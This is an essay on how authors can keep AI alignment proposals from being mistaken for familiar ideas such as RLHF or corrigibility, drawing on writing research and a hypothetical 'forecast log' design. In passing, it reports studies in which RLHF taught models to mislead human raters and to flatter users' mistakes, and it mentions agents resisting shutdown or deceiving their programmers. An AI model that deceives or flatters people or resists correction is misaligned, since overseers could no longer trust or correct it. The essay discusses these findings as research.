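# Writing alignment proposals that resist being mistaken for familiar ideas

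## What happens when a new proposal is mistaken for an old one?

An alignment proposal describes a method or research plan for making an artificial intelligence (AI) system do what its developers or users intend. Most readers of a new proposal already know several older ones and read it with those in mind. Two older ideas that come up especially often are reinforcement learning from human feedback and corrigibility.

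Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that human raters prefer. Developers show people two outputs for the same prompt and ask which is better. They ask for comparisons because the scores people give are inconsistent, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, so they have to pay for fewer human judgements, and train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, adds that developers usually fine-tune the model on demonstrations first, and that some newer methods skip the separate reward model. Either way, developers use human preferences to change the model that produces the outputs.

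A corrigible AI system accepts correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. *New paper* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the report that introduced the notion, calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite rational agents' default incentives to resist. According to *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), the attraction is that developers do not have to write down the whole of human morality first. The idea also guides current practice at Anthropic, whose list of the properties it wants in its Claude models begins with not undermining appropriate human oversight. Some researchers work on the narrower shutdown problem, which concerns agents that shut down on request and do not try to prevent the request. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026)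 points out that corrigibility also includes not deceiving the programmers, repairing safety measures that break, and preserving the programmers' control as the system changes. A reader who takes "corrigible" to mean "has a working off switch" misses these additional requirements.

Misclassification happens when a reader takes a new proposal for an instance of an older idea and so misses a difference that matters in judging it. The nearest older idea is the one informed readers are most likely to mistake the proposal for. After misclassifying a proposal, readers count the older idea's known faults against it, whether or not it has them.

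### Conceptual rounding errors

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit calls the mental step behind such mistakes a conceptual rounding error. People can't remember every idea in full detail, so when a new idea partly overlaps with a familiar one, the easiest way to remember it is as the familiar one. This usually does little harm, but it becomes an error when the conclusion depended on the part that the reader dropped.

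Kulveit's main example is a group of terms for what might go wrong inside an AI system. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer, roughly a process that searches for ways to reach an objective, that arises inside a model during training because finding an optimizer is often the easiest way to solve the training problem. Subagents are distinct agent-like parts of one system, whose objectives may conflict. Inner alignment has no settled meaning, but Kulveit would prefer it to name the general concern with aligning an AI's internal structure. Each term has been popular for a time, and during that time people tended to treat the others as versions of it. But a system might have conflicting subagents from the start, or it might acquire internal conflicts by learning from humans, who have many themselves. A researcher who hears "subagents" and thinks "mesa-optimizers" will look for an optimizer that training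 produced, and may never consider a conflict the system learned from human data.

This account is an insider's observation, and nobody has measured how often proposals are mistaken this way. Kulveit guesses that only a minority of alignment researchers hold coherent versions of all the overlapping ideas. One person who replied found the examples unconvincing and asked for documented cases. Verraes (2021), in *The “It's Just Like...” Heuristic*, also describes the habit in the technology industry, where an expert in an old idea hears a new one, gets a little pleasure from recognizing something familiar, and takes that feeling as permission not to look further. Verraes allows that laziness or status sometimes plays a part, but mostly blames the volume of new information.

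Kulveit advises readers to treat the feeling of "I know this one" as a prompt to put the differences into words. The person who asked for documented cases objected that someone who has already rounded an idea off to a familiar one doesn't feel they have met anything new, so nothing prompts them to check. This seems right, at least for readers in a hurry, and it leaves much of the work of explaining the difference to the author, who already knows it.

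Under Kulveit's post, one objector defended rounding, arguing that people who lump similar ideas together perform a service because many ideas seem importantly different only to their authors. On this view, a precise definition protects an idea, since anyone who knows the definition can see why the idea is separate. When a vague idea is lumped in with others, its vagueness is to blame, and little is lost because it had no clear boundaries to begin with. A respondent agreed that people independently invent the same thing under different names, and that a catchy new term can earn its inventor citations, but rejected the demand for precision. Many useful concepts begin as something that people half grasp and can point to only through examples, and forcing a definition too early may lose what they were pointing at.

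The reply works better for concepts than for proposals. "Inner alignment" may need years of vague use before anyone can say what it covers, but an author who proposes training a model can normally say which model the developers train and on what data. If the author leaves that out, the objector has a point. The objection is harder to accept when it assumes that readers can tell which differences are trivial. Scurvy also came up in the discussion. The Royal Navy replaced Sicilian lemons with West Indian limes, assuming that acidity prevented the disease and that limes were more acidic. Limes contain much less vitamin C, and cases of scurvy reappeared. The full history is more complicated, but the people who made the change must have seen little difference between the two sour fruits.

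### Ideas that round to false

Eric Drexler's *When Ideas Round to False* describes a related failure, in which a complex claim, as it spreads, loses the details that made it true. It may lose its conditions, so that "markets allocate resources efficiently, given competition, transparent prices and no externalities" becomes "markets optimize resource allocation". It may lose its mechanism, as when differential reproduction becomes the belief that evolution improves organisms. It may also lose its structure, as when a plan with several interlocking components is reduced to a simple proposal that would surely fail. Lost structure is a particular concern for alignment proposals, because a design's safety may depend on which component receives which training signal.

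Drexler distinguishes three failure modes by how people respond to the false version of an idea. They may accept it because its link to the true version makes it seem credible. They may recognize that it is false and reject the true version too. In the third mode, this rejection can spread across a whole society. The false version becomes the one everybody knows, experts rightly and repeatedly refute it, and their refutations discredit an original that few people have read. Drexler calls this third mode "gatekeepers misfiring", and his main example is his own work on molecular manufacturing.

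That makes him an interested party, though others have noticed the same thing about his readers. The essay *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, by someone who has followed his writing for more than a decade, argues that people who dismiss his work have almost always misread it, perhaps because they mistake his claims for simpler ones. The essay also warns that his writing is abstract and dense, and often challenges readers' concepts implicitly, so he may have helped cause the misreadings.

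The two accounts differ slightly. In Kulveit's, people absorb a new idea into a similar older one, which may be perfectly sound. In Drexler's, an idea turns into a false version of itself, which need not resemble any earlier idea. Misclassification is closer to Kulveit's case, but Drexler's modes are still useful for thinking about its effects because they include mistakes that make a proposal look better than it is. For example, a reader who admires the older idea may credit the new one with strengths it does not have.

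### The forecast log

The forecast log, a small proposal invented for illustration, shows how this works. Suppose an AI agent does a company's computer work and sometimes has to take an irreversible action, such as deleting old backups. Before each such action, a separate model predicts the probability that human overseers will approve of it when they review it a week later. The developers train this forecasting model only on accuracy, so a forecast of 10% scores well if the overseers disapprove. They never train the agent on the forecasts or on the overseers' verdicts.

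Many readers who see a proposal with human approval, a model that predicts it and an AI agent will conclude that the proposal is just RLHF. RLHF does also use a model that learns to predict human judgements. These readers will then raise a well-known objection to RLHF, that the agent will learn to please its raters.

Against RLHF the objection has good evidence behind it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that RLHF raised human approval of a model's answers by between 6.0% and 14.3%, depending on the task and the reward signal, while correctness barely rose. Human evaluators also made more errors in judging the answers afterwards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a related fault, agreeing with a user's mistakes, can grow during training. They start from a standard idealisation of what RLHF does to a model:

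π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the model gave response y to prompt x before this stage of training, π(y | x) is the probability afterwards, r is the learned reward, and β measures how strongly the developers optimize for high reward. Training makes high-reward responses more likely, and a larger β increases this effect. If responses that agree with a mistaken user tend to earn high rewards, the model will produce more of them after training. To measure how often that condition holds, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user also stated a wrong belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

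The acting model in the forecast log doesn't go through this process, because no reward from the forecasts or verdicts is used in its training. For the overseers' approval, β is therefore zero, the exponential term equals 1, and the formula gives back the model that the developers started with. If they had already used RLHF on that model, it keeps any tendency to please that it acquired, but the forecast log doesn't strengthen that tendency.

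The forecast log has its own weaknesses. Overseers can be wrong, and if a harmful action still looks fine after a week, an accurate forecaster will predict approval. A less obvious problem is that people could use the forecasts to choose actions. If the company let its agent suggest ten actions and carried out the one with the best forecast, it would be selecting for approval without having trained the agent. Shapira and colleagues find that best-of-N, a procedure in which a system generates several candidate responses and returns the one with the highest reward, amplifies agreement in much the same way as training does. A critic who has dismissed the forecast log as RLHF is unlikely to notice this problem. An admirer of RLHF could wrongly assume that the agent has learned to respect its overseers from the log, which does not train the agent at all.

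### Three reactions that look alike

A reader who says "This is just RLHF" may have misunderstood the proposal, or may understand it and have a different objection. One reader believes that the verdicts feed back into the agent's training, and would withdraw the objection on learning that they do not. A second knows how the training works but worries that overseers cannot recognise a harmful action even after a week. This reader is right to treat RLHF and the forecast log alike for that purpose, because both depend on human judgement. A third understands the proposal and thinks the difference would matter if it lasted, but expects developers under commercial pressure to train on the growing store of verdicts before long.

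Clearer writing helps only readers who missed the difference between the new proposal and the old one. Some readers see the difference but find it unimportant, and the author should concede their point. Others doubt that the difference will last, and they need an argument about what developers will do. Authors are tempted to assume that all their critics missed the difference.

Real proposals are harder to sort. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) present Scientist AI, a design built around a model that estimates how probable statements are and whose training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. It is similar to the forecasting model in the forecast log, but not identical. If overseers saw a forecast before giving their verdict, the forecast might sway them, and training on that verdict would then reward the forecaster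 partly for its own influence. Bengio and colleagues rule out such rewards. The closest older idea to theirs is the AI oracle, a system that only answers questions. They write that earlier work on oracles tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence, while they want to train a system that is unlikely to develop preferences at all.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* repeats an objection first made more than ten years ago against "tool AI", meaning AI that serves as an instrument and does not act by itself. The objection is that a system asked how to cure cancer might return a plan that includes building an AI agent. The critic may have seen how Scientist AI differs from tool AI and judged the difference irrelevant, because a system without preferences can still give an answer that is dangerous to follow, and Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their claims. Or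 the critic may have missed a difference, since the cancer example ignores the design's guardrail, which withholds an answer when the predicted harm passes a threshold. Elsewhere the post simply disagrees with the proposal, arguing that no system can learn what causes what without acting on the world or making causal assumptions.

Bengio accepts some responsibility for how people have understood Scientist AI. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin said he had thought the core of the idea was that Scientist AI is not an agent. Bengio answered that his way of communicating it "could have been better" because he had concentrated on non-agentic predictors that could serve as safe oracles, while his research programme goes on to build an agent on the same principles.

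Verraes recommends a question that would help here. People can ask themselves or a critic what makes the new thing different from the old one. If a critic answers correctly and still says "just RLHF", that is an opinion about the proposal. But a critic who can't answer has probably missed the difference, and a better draft might have prevented that.

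## How can an author find out how a draft will be misread?

Verraes's question, what makes the new thing different from the old one, is more useful before publication than after, because the author can still change the text. By asking a few readers of a draft, the author can learn which of them missed the difference. Asking is worthwhile because experiments on written communication suggest that authors are bad at imagining how a draft will come across.

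In *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005), the psychologist Justin Kruger and colleagues report five experiments in which people tended to overestimate how well they got their meaning across by e-mail. Tone and emotion are hard to convey without gesture, emphasis or intonation, and senders often underestimated this difficulty. The last two experiments suggested that the cause was egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective when judging someone else's. People who write a sarcastic sentence hear the sarcasm when they reread it, so they have trouble noticing that a stranger might not.

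Kruger and colleagues studied tone, and a technical proposal rarely depends on tone, but the same thing could easily happen with facts. The sentence "a model predicts whether the overseers will approve" leaves out the fact that the agent never learns from the prediction. The inventor of the forecast log already knows this and fills it in at every rereading.

Asking a close colleague may not help much. *The closeness-communication bias* (Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues, 2010) proposes that closeness can lead people to overestimate how well they communicate with each other. A colleague who has been hearing about the idea for months is also a worse test reader because they can fill the gaps in the draft from memory.

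Authors also need feedback from readers, because trying harder to think of the reader is not enough. *The Role of Readers in Writing Development* (Rijlaarsdam, Braaksma and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment by Sato and Matsushima in which ninth-grade pupils wrote descriptions of geometrical figures for younger pupils to draw from. The descriptions improved when the writers received feedback from the younger pupils, but not when they were told to attend to their audience. The benefit of the feedback carried over to later writing tasks.

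### Picking the right figure

The psychologists Matthew Traxler and Morton Ann Gernsbacher ran the experiments closest to misclassification. In *Improving Written Communication Through Minimal Feedback* (1992), one group of people wrote descriptions of geometric figures, and another group used the descriptions to pick each figure out of a set of similar ones. Only half of the writers then learned how well their readers had done. All the writers revised their descriptions, and those who had received feedback improved theirs more.

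In a second experiment, Traxler and Gernsbacher had the writers describe a new set of figures. Those who had received feedback on their earlier descriptions also wrote better new ones. These writers had apparently learned something about how readers interpret descriptions, as well as which of their own sentences had failed.

In *Improving Written Communication Through Perspective-taking* (1993), Traxler and Gernsbacher had half of the writers do the reading task that their own readers would do later, while the other half did a control task. In the first two of three experiments, the writers who had done the readers' task improved their descriptions, and the control writers did not. The third experiment ruled out the explanation that the successful writers had picked up good ideas from seeing other people's descriptions. According to Rijlaarsdam and colleagues, doing the readers' task itself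 produced the improvement.

A later version of the task with school pupils gives an idea of how large such gains can be. Holliway (2002), in *Perspective-taking in Young Writer's Descriptive Writing*, asked 154 fifth- and ninth-graders to describe three figures each, so a reader could correctly match at most three descriptions per pupil. In the next session, a week later, every pupil learned which descriptions the reader had matched correctly, and then revised. One group received only this feedback. Another also rated how clear a picture three other pupils' descriptions gave. A third also used three descriptions by other pupils to pick out figures, as the readers had done. In the last session, everyone described three new figures. The averages below combine the two grades.

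| What the writers received | First descriptions | Revised descriptions | New figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | 1.95 | 2.28 | 1.93 |
| Feedback, and rated other descriptions | 2.04 | 2.20 | 2.34 |
| Feedback, and did the readers' task | 1.67 | 2.20 | 2.38 |

Readers correctly matched about 56% of the first descriptions from the group that did the readers' task, 73% of its revised descriptions and 79% of its descriptions of new figures. Only this group's improvement was statistically significant, but it started with the lowest scores and so had the most room to improve. The pupils who only rated descriptions finished with almost the same scores. The experiment moderately supports the idea that writers learn more from using a text than from commenting on one. It gives less support for bare feedback, which had been enough for Traxler and Gernsbacher's college students.

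Holliway also suggests that the clearest gains came with new figures because writers who revise have the old text in front of them and tend to focus on it unless they deliberately think of alternatives. An author whose key paragraph keeps being misread might therefore do better to put it away and write a new one.

A description of a figure is much simpler than an argument about AI, and there is no dispute about whether the reader picked the right figure. Somebody has to judge whether a reader has understood a proposal, and the reader may have understood only half of it. An even bigger difference is that readers of these descriptions started with no favourite figure in mind, whereas readers misclassify proposals because they already know something similar. The experiments support the general claim that writers need information from actual readers, but they can't show how much testing a draft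 would reduce misclassification of alignment proposals.

### Readers who think aloud

Writers can learn from a score that a description failed, but not where. To find where, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s asked people to think aloud as they worked through a document, and writers used the transcripts to revise it. In one transcript, a newcomer to the text editor Emacs guesses that "fill text" means putting data from one text into another, when it actually means adjusting line breaks. The manual's writer would have had little reason to suspect that such a short phrase could mislead a reader.

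Karen Schriver noticed that colleagues who had done this for years seemed better at planning new documents than experienced editors. She tested whether the skill could be taught in a study of 117 college students in ten writing classes (*What Can Document Designers Learn from Usability Testing?*, 1992). Five of the classes took ten lessons built on poorly written computer instructions. In each lesson, the students marked where they expected a beginner to have trouble and described the trouble. They then read a transcript of a real beginner struggling with the same text and looked for problems they had missed. The other five classes learned to think about readers through more familiar methods, such as role playing, audience analysis and peer criticism.

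Before and after the lessons, all the students predicted where first-year students would have difficulty with short science articles from *Time* and *Newsweek*. Schriver checked the predictions against transcripts from 30 first-year students, and counted a passage as a problem if at least three of them had trouble there. In the classes that had studied transcripts, the average number of correct predictions rose from 3.25 to 5.25. In the other classes it fell from 3.04 to 2.46, but this change was not statistically significant.

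Students could have scored well by marking nearly everything as a problem, so Schriver also compared their correct predictions with their false alarms. The classes that had studied transcripts became better at telling real problems from harmless passages. They also learned to notice omissions, such as a gap in the logic or a missing example. The average number of omissions they reported per text rose from 0.84 at the start to 3.76 at the end, while the other classes' average rose only from 0.65 to 0.96.

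This matters for alignment proposals because authors often leave out the fact that separates their proposal from an older idea. The students also practised on computer manuals and were tested on science articles, so the skill carried over to another kind of text. Schriver measured how well students predicted readers' problems, but did not check whether they went on to write documents that readers understood better.

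Thinking aloud can miss readers who mistake a proposal for a familiar idea. Schriver's raters looked for statements that signalled confusion or misunderstanding, which beginners make often. But a researcher who mistakes the forecast log for RLHF may read the whole draft comfortably and never sound confused. Kulveit's critic made a similar point about readers who have already rounded an idea off to one they know. To catch these readers, an author has to ask for something they will get wrong if they have misunderstood the draft.

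### Testing a draft

The procedure that follows puts these findings together with some reasoning about misclassification. Nobody in the studies above tried it on alignment proposals.

The author first needs readers who know the older idea closest to the proposal. For the forecast log, these are people who could explain RLHF without looking it up. Newcomers to the field can help find undefined terms, but they can't mistake the proposal for a method they have never heard of. The readers should not have discussed the proposal with the author.

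Before sending the draft out, the author writes down what a correct restatement has to include. For the forecast log, the list might have three items: a separate model makes the forecasts, the developers train that model only on accuracy, and they never train the agent on the forecasts or the verdicts. Without a list written beforehand, an author marking the answers can easily read the intended meaning into a vague restatement, just as they read it into the draft. Having a second person mark the answers from the list is safer still.

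The next method is the paraphrase test, in which a reader restates the draft in their own words and the author checks the restatement for errors. Asking "Was that clear?" doesn't replace this test, because a reader who has misclassified the proposal will sincerely say yes. The reader should put the draft away before answering, or they may copy its phrases without having understood them. Waiting a day is better if the reader is willing. Kulveit explains rounding errors in terms of what people manage to remember, and a reader may understand a distinction while reading but forget it by the next morning.

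Suppose the first draft of the forecast log contains this sentence: "Before each irreversible action, a model trained on human verdicts predicts whether the overseers will approve." A test reader restates it as "They train a model to predict approval, and the agent learns to do whatever scores well." The first half is right, but the reader supplied the second half from RLHF. Nothing in the draft states it or rules it out, so this is one of Schriver's problems of omission.

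Some restatements will be too short or too vague to mark. For example, "It uses predicted approval to oversee an agent" fits both the forecast log and RLHF. The author therefore also asks a question whose answer differs between the proposal and the nearest older idea. For the forecast log, the author could ask, "Over a month, the overseers reject fifty deletions of old backups. What will the system do differently next month?" If the developers used RLHF to train the agent on those verdicts, it would become less likely to attempt such deletions. In the forecast log, the forecasting model would learn to give such deletions a lower chance of approval, but the agent would be as likely to attempt them as before.

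A more direct question, such as "Do the developers train the agent on the verdicts?", would work less well because it reveals where the difference lies, and readers who had never thought about it would still guess right half the time. The question about deletions doesn't reveal the difference. It also makes readers use the proposal to work something out, which is closer to picking a figure from a description than to judging the description.

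A reader who expects the agent to change its behavior has missed the difference, so the draft needs revising. A reader who answers correctly but still says "This is just RLHF" has some other objection, which clearer wording won't remove. Another reader may answer correctly but ask what the forecasts are for if the agent carries on as before. This is a fair question, because the sentence in the draft leaves out what anyone does when a forecast is low. The author has then found a gap in the draft that is unrelated to RLHF, and perhaps one in the proposal too.

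When a reader misunderstands the draft, the author can ask which words gave them the wrong idea. In this example it would probably be "a model trained on human verdicts", which sounds like a reward model. The author could change it to "The developers use the verdicts to train the forecasting model and nothing else." The author then needs new readers for the next round, because the earlier ones have thought about the question and may have learned the answer, so their success would be weak evidence that the revised text is clearer.

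A few readers are enough to reveal a common misreading, but not to show that a draft is safe. If a fraction p of the intended audience would misread the draft, and the author picks n readers at random from that audience, the probability that none of them misreads it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a misreading affects three people in ten (p = 0.3), there is about a 17% chance that none of five test readers will make it. With ten readers, the chance falls below 3%. Few authors will find ten suitable people for every round, but they could use two or three while the draft is still changing and save a larger group for the version they mean to publish.

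These figures are also optimistic, because test readers have agreed to read the draft, know that someone will ask them about it, and will probably finish it. Many members of the public will read only the title and the opening paragraph. An author can partly imitate this by giving a few readers only the opening, or only two minutes, before asking the same question. If these readers mistake the forecast log for RLHF and those who read the whole draft don't, the sentence that distinguishes the two probably comes too late.

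Authors can also do the reader's job themselves, as in Traxler and Gernsbacher's second approach. Two authors with unpublished proposals could swap drafts, restate what they read and answer each other's questions. An author who misreads a colleague's proposal and finds out which sentence caused the mistake may learn more about their own draft than they would by rereading it again.

### Language models as test readers

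A language model can restate each new version of a draft in seconds, which makes it an attractive substitute for busy people. The experiments described above all used human readers, so they can't show whether models and people misread a draft in the same places. One reason to expect differences is that a model processes the whole draft, while a hurried person may stop after a paragraph. Another is that people have read different things and hold different views about RLHF, so ten restatements from one model aren't equivalent to ten from different people.

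A wrong restatement is still useful. If the model writes that the agent learns from the overseers' verdicts, the author can look for the words that allowed this reading and decide whether a person might make the same mistake. The mistake may also appear in AI-written summaries of the published proposal. A correct restatement is weaker evidence of how people will read the draft, since the model may have caught a qualification in the ninth paragraph that most people would miss.

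When testing a draft on a model, the author should start a new conversation each time and supply only the draft. A model that has helped write the proposal or seen the author's notes already knows what the author means, as a colleague who had discussed the idea would. Before testing the draft on people, the author can also ask the model which existing ideas an informed reader might confuse with the proposal. The author may be wrong about which older idea is closest, and would then recruit the wrong readers.

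An author or research group that tests drafts regularly could use Schriver's scoring method to find out how far to trust a model. They would collect the model's restatements of each draft before showing it to people, then count how many of the people's misreadings the model also produced and how many of the model's misreadings no person shared. A model that produces most of the people's misreadings would be a good first filter, even with some false alarms. If it misses most of them, an accurate restatement from the model is only weak evidence that people will read the draft correctly.

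### When feedback pulls an idea back

Test readers can also harm a draft, because talking about an original idea can pull it back towards the mainstream. Andy Matuschak, in *Conversation with others often emphasizes the most well-understood elements of an idea*, calls this a kind of regression to the mean for ideas. The familiar parts are the easiest to explain and grasp, and other people already have plenty of thoughts about them, so most replies concern those parts. The new part is often what the author understands least well, and it may appear only as an odd adverb or a harmless-looking qualifier that the listener passes over.

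In the forecast log example, several test readers might suggest calling the forecasting model a reward model, because everyone knows that term. Others might advise cutting the sentence about what the developers don't train, because it looks like a technical detail. Both changes would make the draft easier to read but the proposal easier to misclassify. Readers' restatements are good evidence of what they understood, but their suggested fixes are less reliable, particularly when they have not yet seen what is new in the draft, so it is safer to revise from the errors in the restatements.

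Some people are much better at this than others. Matuschak praises Michael Nielsen, who, on hearing an idea that seems fairly banal, deliberately probes the places where Matuschak is struggling to get past the usual interpretation. A test reader who asks "Why did you say *only* on accuracy?" is doing the same for the forecast log, and is worth consulting again on the next proposal.

Matuschak's warning matters most early on, when an idea is still emerging. His note grew out of a conversation with the designer Bret Victor, who had just presented his work at a major research lab and said he needed a week alone in a cabin to begin to hear his own thoughts again. An author who can't yet list what a correct restatement must include is probably at that early stage. Such an author has nothing definite to check readers' answers against, and the readers' guesses about what the author means may replace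 the author's own idea.

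## Does a "what this is not" section work?

If test readers keep mistaking the forecast log for RLHF, the author can add a denial, which is a sentence or section that says what a proposal is not or does not claim. Experiments in education suggest that naming a likely mistake helps readers if the author also explains what is true instead. There is less reason to trust a bare "this is not X". In one well-documented alignment dispute, several prominent readers attributed to an author a claim he had explicitly rejected.

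### Predicting what readers will hear

Duncan Sabien (2021), in *Ruling Out Everything Else*, describes the technique in steps. Writers first find words that match the idea in their heads. They then look for how those words will predictably mislead their particular audience, and rule out the most likely, most serious or most emotionally charged misunderstandings before anyone voices them.

This advice is based on Sabien's view that the meaning of a phrase is a distribution, the range of things that different people in an audience will take it to mean. If a speaker mentions a tree, some listeners imagine an oak, some a palm and a few a family tree. The main effect of saying "magnolia" is to rule out nearly all of these possibilities, even though the word seems to add a detail.

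Listeners easily give up a first guess about a tree. But some subjects have well-known positions that people feel strongly about, and a reader who meets an idea close to one of them tends to mistake it for that position. This is Kulveit's rounding error, seen from the writer's side. Correcting the first guess may not be enough, because people rarely abandon their whole framework at once. Someone who learns that you weren't pointing at the pen on the desk will assume you meant the cup. In the same way, a reader who learns that the forecast log isn't RLHF may decide it's a filter that blocks unpopular actions.

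Sabien calls the barrier between an idea and similar ones a "meaning moat", and argues that building one takes more work when the wrong idea is closer to the intended one and when the audience feels more strongly about the wrong idea. Saying "not that" is often enough if the nearest familiar idea is quite different. When the two are hard to tell apart, the writer has to admit the resemblance and explain why a sensible person might confuse them before showing where they differ.

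The evidence for this is mostly Sabien's twenty years of teaching, managing and writing, plus a small test. In disputes over what someone's words meant, Sabien predicts that more than seventy out of a hundred suitable people would read them a certain way. The other person disagreed with about four of roughly thirty such predictions, and informal polls supported Sabien in three of those. The record is good but very small, and it covers only words already in dispute. Kruger's e-mail experiments suggest that predicting misreadings of one's own unpublished draft is harder. An author who has asked test readers to restate the proposal can use their mistakes to choose which misreadings to deny.

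The essay's commenters were more worried about cost. One pointed out that ruling things out takes words, that the essay itself was very long, and that the people who most needed its advice would probably stop reading early. The commenter imagined a short argument that 20% of its readers misunderstand and a version five times as long that only 5% misunderstand. If a fraction k of the short version's readers would finish the long one, the long version gives more people the right idea only when

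0.95k > 0.80

which means that k has to be above about 84%. Few texts could grow fivefold and keep that many readers. But the long version always produces fewer misreadings, because 0.05k is less than 0.20 whatever k is. An author who mainly wants to be understood by as many people as possible should therefore cut, while one who fears that a false version will spread has more reason to pay for the extra length. In practice, one well-chosen denial costs a sentence or two, and the cost becomes serious when an author tries to exclude every reading that anybody might have.

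Another commenter on the essay writes both for machine-learning researchers and for readers of LessWrong, the forum where it appeared. To the researchers, "reward" means roughly whatever the training optimizes, but many LessWrong readers associate it with a signal that an AI might seize control of. The commenter said that explaining this each time would be tedious and would put off researchers who had never thought of the second meaning. Sabien replied that the tedium was part of the job and offered five-to-one odds that the explanation would be less trouble than the misunderstandings. Someone else suggested a footnote, which works well when only a minority of readers are likely to make the mistake. But most readers of an alignment proposal will know RLHF, so a statement that the proposal isn't RLHF belongs in the main text.

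### What refutation texts do

Educational psychologists have tested a more structured kind of denial, called a refutation text, on thousands of people. A refutation text states a likely misconception, says it is wrong and gives the correct account, usually with an explanation. One about the seasons might read, "Many people think that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. This is wrong. The Earth's axis is tilted, and in summer your half of the planet leans towards the Sun, so sunlight strikes it more directly and for longer each day." An ordinary expository text would contain only the part about the tilt.

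The usual explanation for why repeating a mistake can help correct it is co-activation. According to this theory, an old belief stays in long-term memory after someone learns a new one, and the two compete. Someone who reads only about the tilted axis may learn it without thinking of the distance theory, and still answer with the distance theory the next time the subject comes up. A refutation text makes the reader think of both at once, so the reader can notice that they conflict. The explanation then helps the reader choose the correct one later. On this account, the two ideas need to be close together in the text, so a denial in the introduction would lose much of its benefit if the explanation came ten pages later.

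The average benefit of refutation text is modest. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) combined 44 comparisons covering 3,869 people and found that readers of refutation texts scored an average of 0.41 standard deviations higher than readers of other texts (Hedges' g = 0.41). *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) gathered 294 effect sizes from 71 articles, 18 of them unpublished, and found little sign that missing studies had inflated the results. It calculated effects both from scores after reading and from the change in scores from before reading to after.

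| Outcome | How measured | Average effect (g) | Range expected in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | Scores after reading | 0.37 | −0.53 to 1.26 |
| Accurate beliefs | Change from before to after | 0.36 | −0.41 to 1.12 |
| Inaccurate beliefs | Scores after reading | −0.38 | −0.83 to 0.07 |
| Inaccurate beliefs | Change from before to after | −0.31 | −0.38 to −0.24 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.37 means that the average reader of a refutation text does better than about 64% of the people who read something else. The negative figures are also improvements, because they mean that readers held fewer false beliefs. The last column is the 95% prediction interval, the estimated range for the effect in a new, comparable study. For accurate beliefs it runs from moderate harm to a very large benefit, so the average is a poor guide to what one particular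 text will do.

Danielson and colleagues examined 26 factors that might explain why some refutations work and others fail, including the subject, the length and style of the text, the age of the readers and whether the topic was controversial. None explained the variation. They take this as a sign that the structure itself is effective in almost any setting, although they acknowledge that some of the comparisons included too few studies to detect a difference. An author can't use these results to predict whether a given refutation will work, which is another reason to test it on readers.

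It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. Across all the studies, Danielson and colleagues found no relation between the size of the effect and the delay before the test. Individual experiments vary more. In one that they describe, a refutation of myths about autism worked on teachers, behaviour analysts and other professionals right after they read it, but the effect later faded, even among those who knew a lot about autism. In another, on climate change, the advantage shrank with time but did not vanish. Critics may discuss a proposal for months, so fading matters more here than it would for an exam at the end of a lesson.

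A review by Zengilowski and colleagues (2021) was more sceptical of the whole literature. Only 14% of the articles it covered tested people solely after reading. The others also tested them beforehand, and a question about why summer is warm may bring the distance theory to mind, so some of the benefit credited to the text could come from a test that readers of an alignment proposal won't take. The meta-analysis by Danielson and colleagues doesn't fully remove this worry, because 98 of their 222 after-reading effects on accurate beliefs came from studies that had also tested people beforehand. They do cite a newer experiment that gave the first test to only some participants. Taking it gave people an advantage, but refutation texts beat expository ones either way. Zengilowski and colleagues also noted that nearly half of the articles they reviewed covered a handful of topics, such as Newtonian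 physics, evolution and vaccines.

### A misconception is not a misclassification

Going from schoolbook physics to alignment proposals is a big extrapolation, because the readers' mistakes are different. Someone who thinks distance from the sun causes the seasons had a false belief about the world before reading the text. A reader who mistakes the forecast log for RLHF may understand RLHF perfectly, so there is no false theory to refute. They misunderstand what the author means, because on reading the draft they wrongly matched one idea to another.

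A denial could be more effective than a refutation text because the reader has held the mistaken view for only a few minutes and has no stake in it, and the author knows best what the proposal involves. It could also be less effective. Scientists can say confidently that the distance theory is wrong, but RLHF and the forecast log do have a lot in common, so a reader who is told "this is wrong" may argue about how much the two must differ to count as different.

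Blog readers can also leave at any moment, whereas most samples in the meta-analysis were college students, and many of them read in class or with a researcher present. Danielson and colleagues found only four unsupervised studies outside a course. The average effect in those studies was 0.24 when measured by scores after reading, which was not statistically different from zero, and 0.58 when measured by change in scores. Four studies are too few to settle whether the effect holds for unsupervised readers.

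Even when refutation texts made people's beliefs more accurate, they did not reliably change attitudes, though only seven studies measured attitudes. A good denial will therefore probably change what critics think the proposal is before it changes whether they like it.

Later studies of refutations found that mentioning a wrong idea rarely plants it in readers who would never have thought of it, and that the effect is small when it occurs. Psychologists once took this risk seriously, and some authors worry about it, but Danielson and colleagues found no evidence that such backfire effects are widespread. These findings apply to texts that include the correct account, since the experiments tested texts of that kind.

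### How a denial can leave the wrong idea behind

Research on negation gives a reason to be careful about denying a misreading without giving the correct account. Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004), in *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"*, distinguish two ways people may store a negated description. If they have a ready opposite for the word, they can replace the whole phrase with it, so "not tidy" becomes "messy". If they don't, they tend to store the original word with a "not" attached. The word still calls up its usual associations, and people may later remember the description without the "not".

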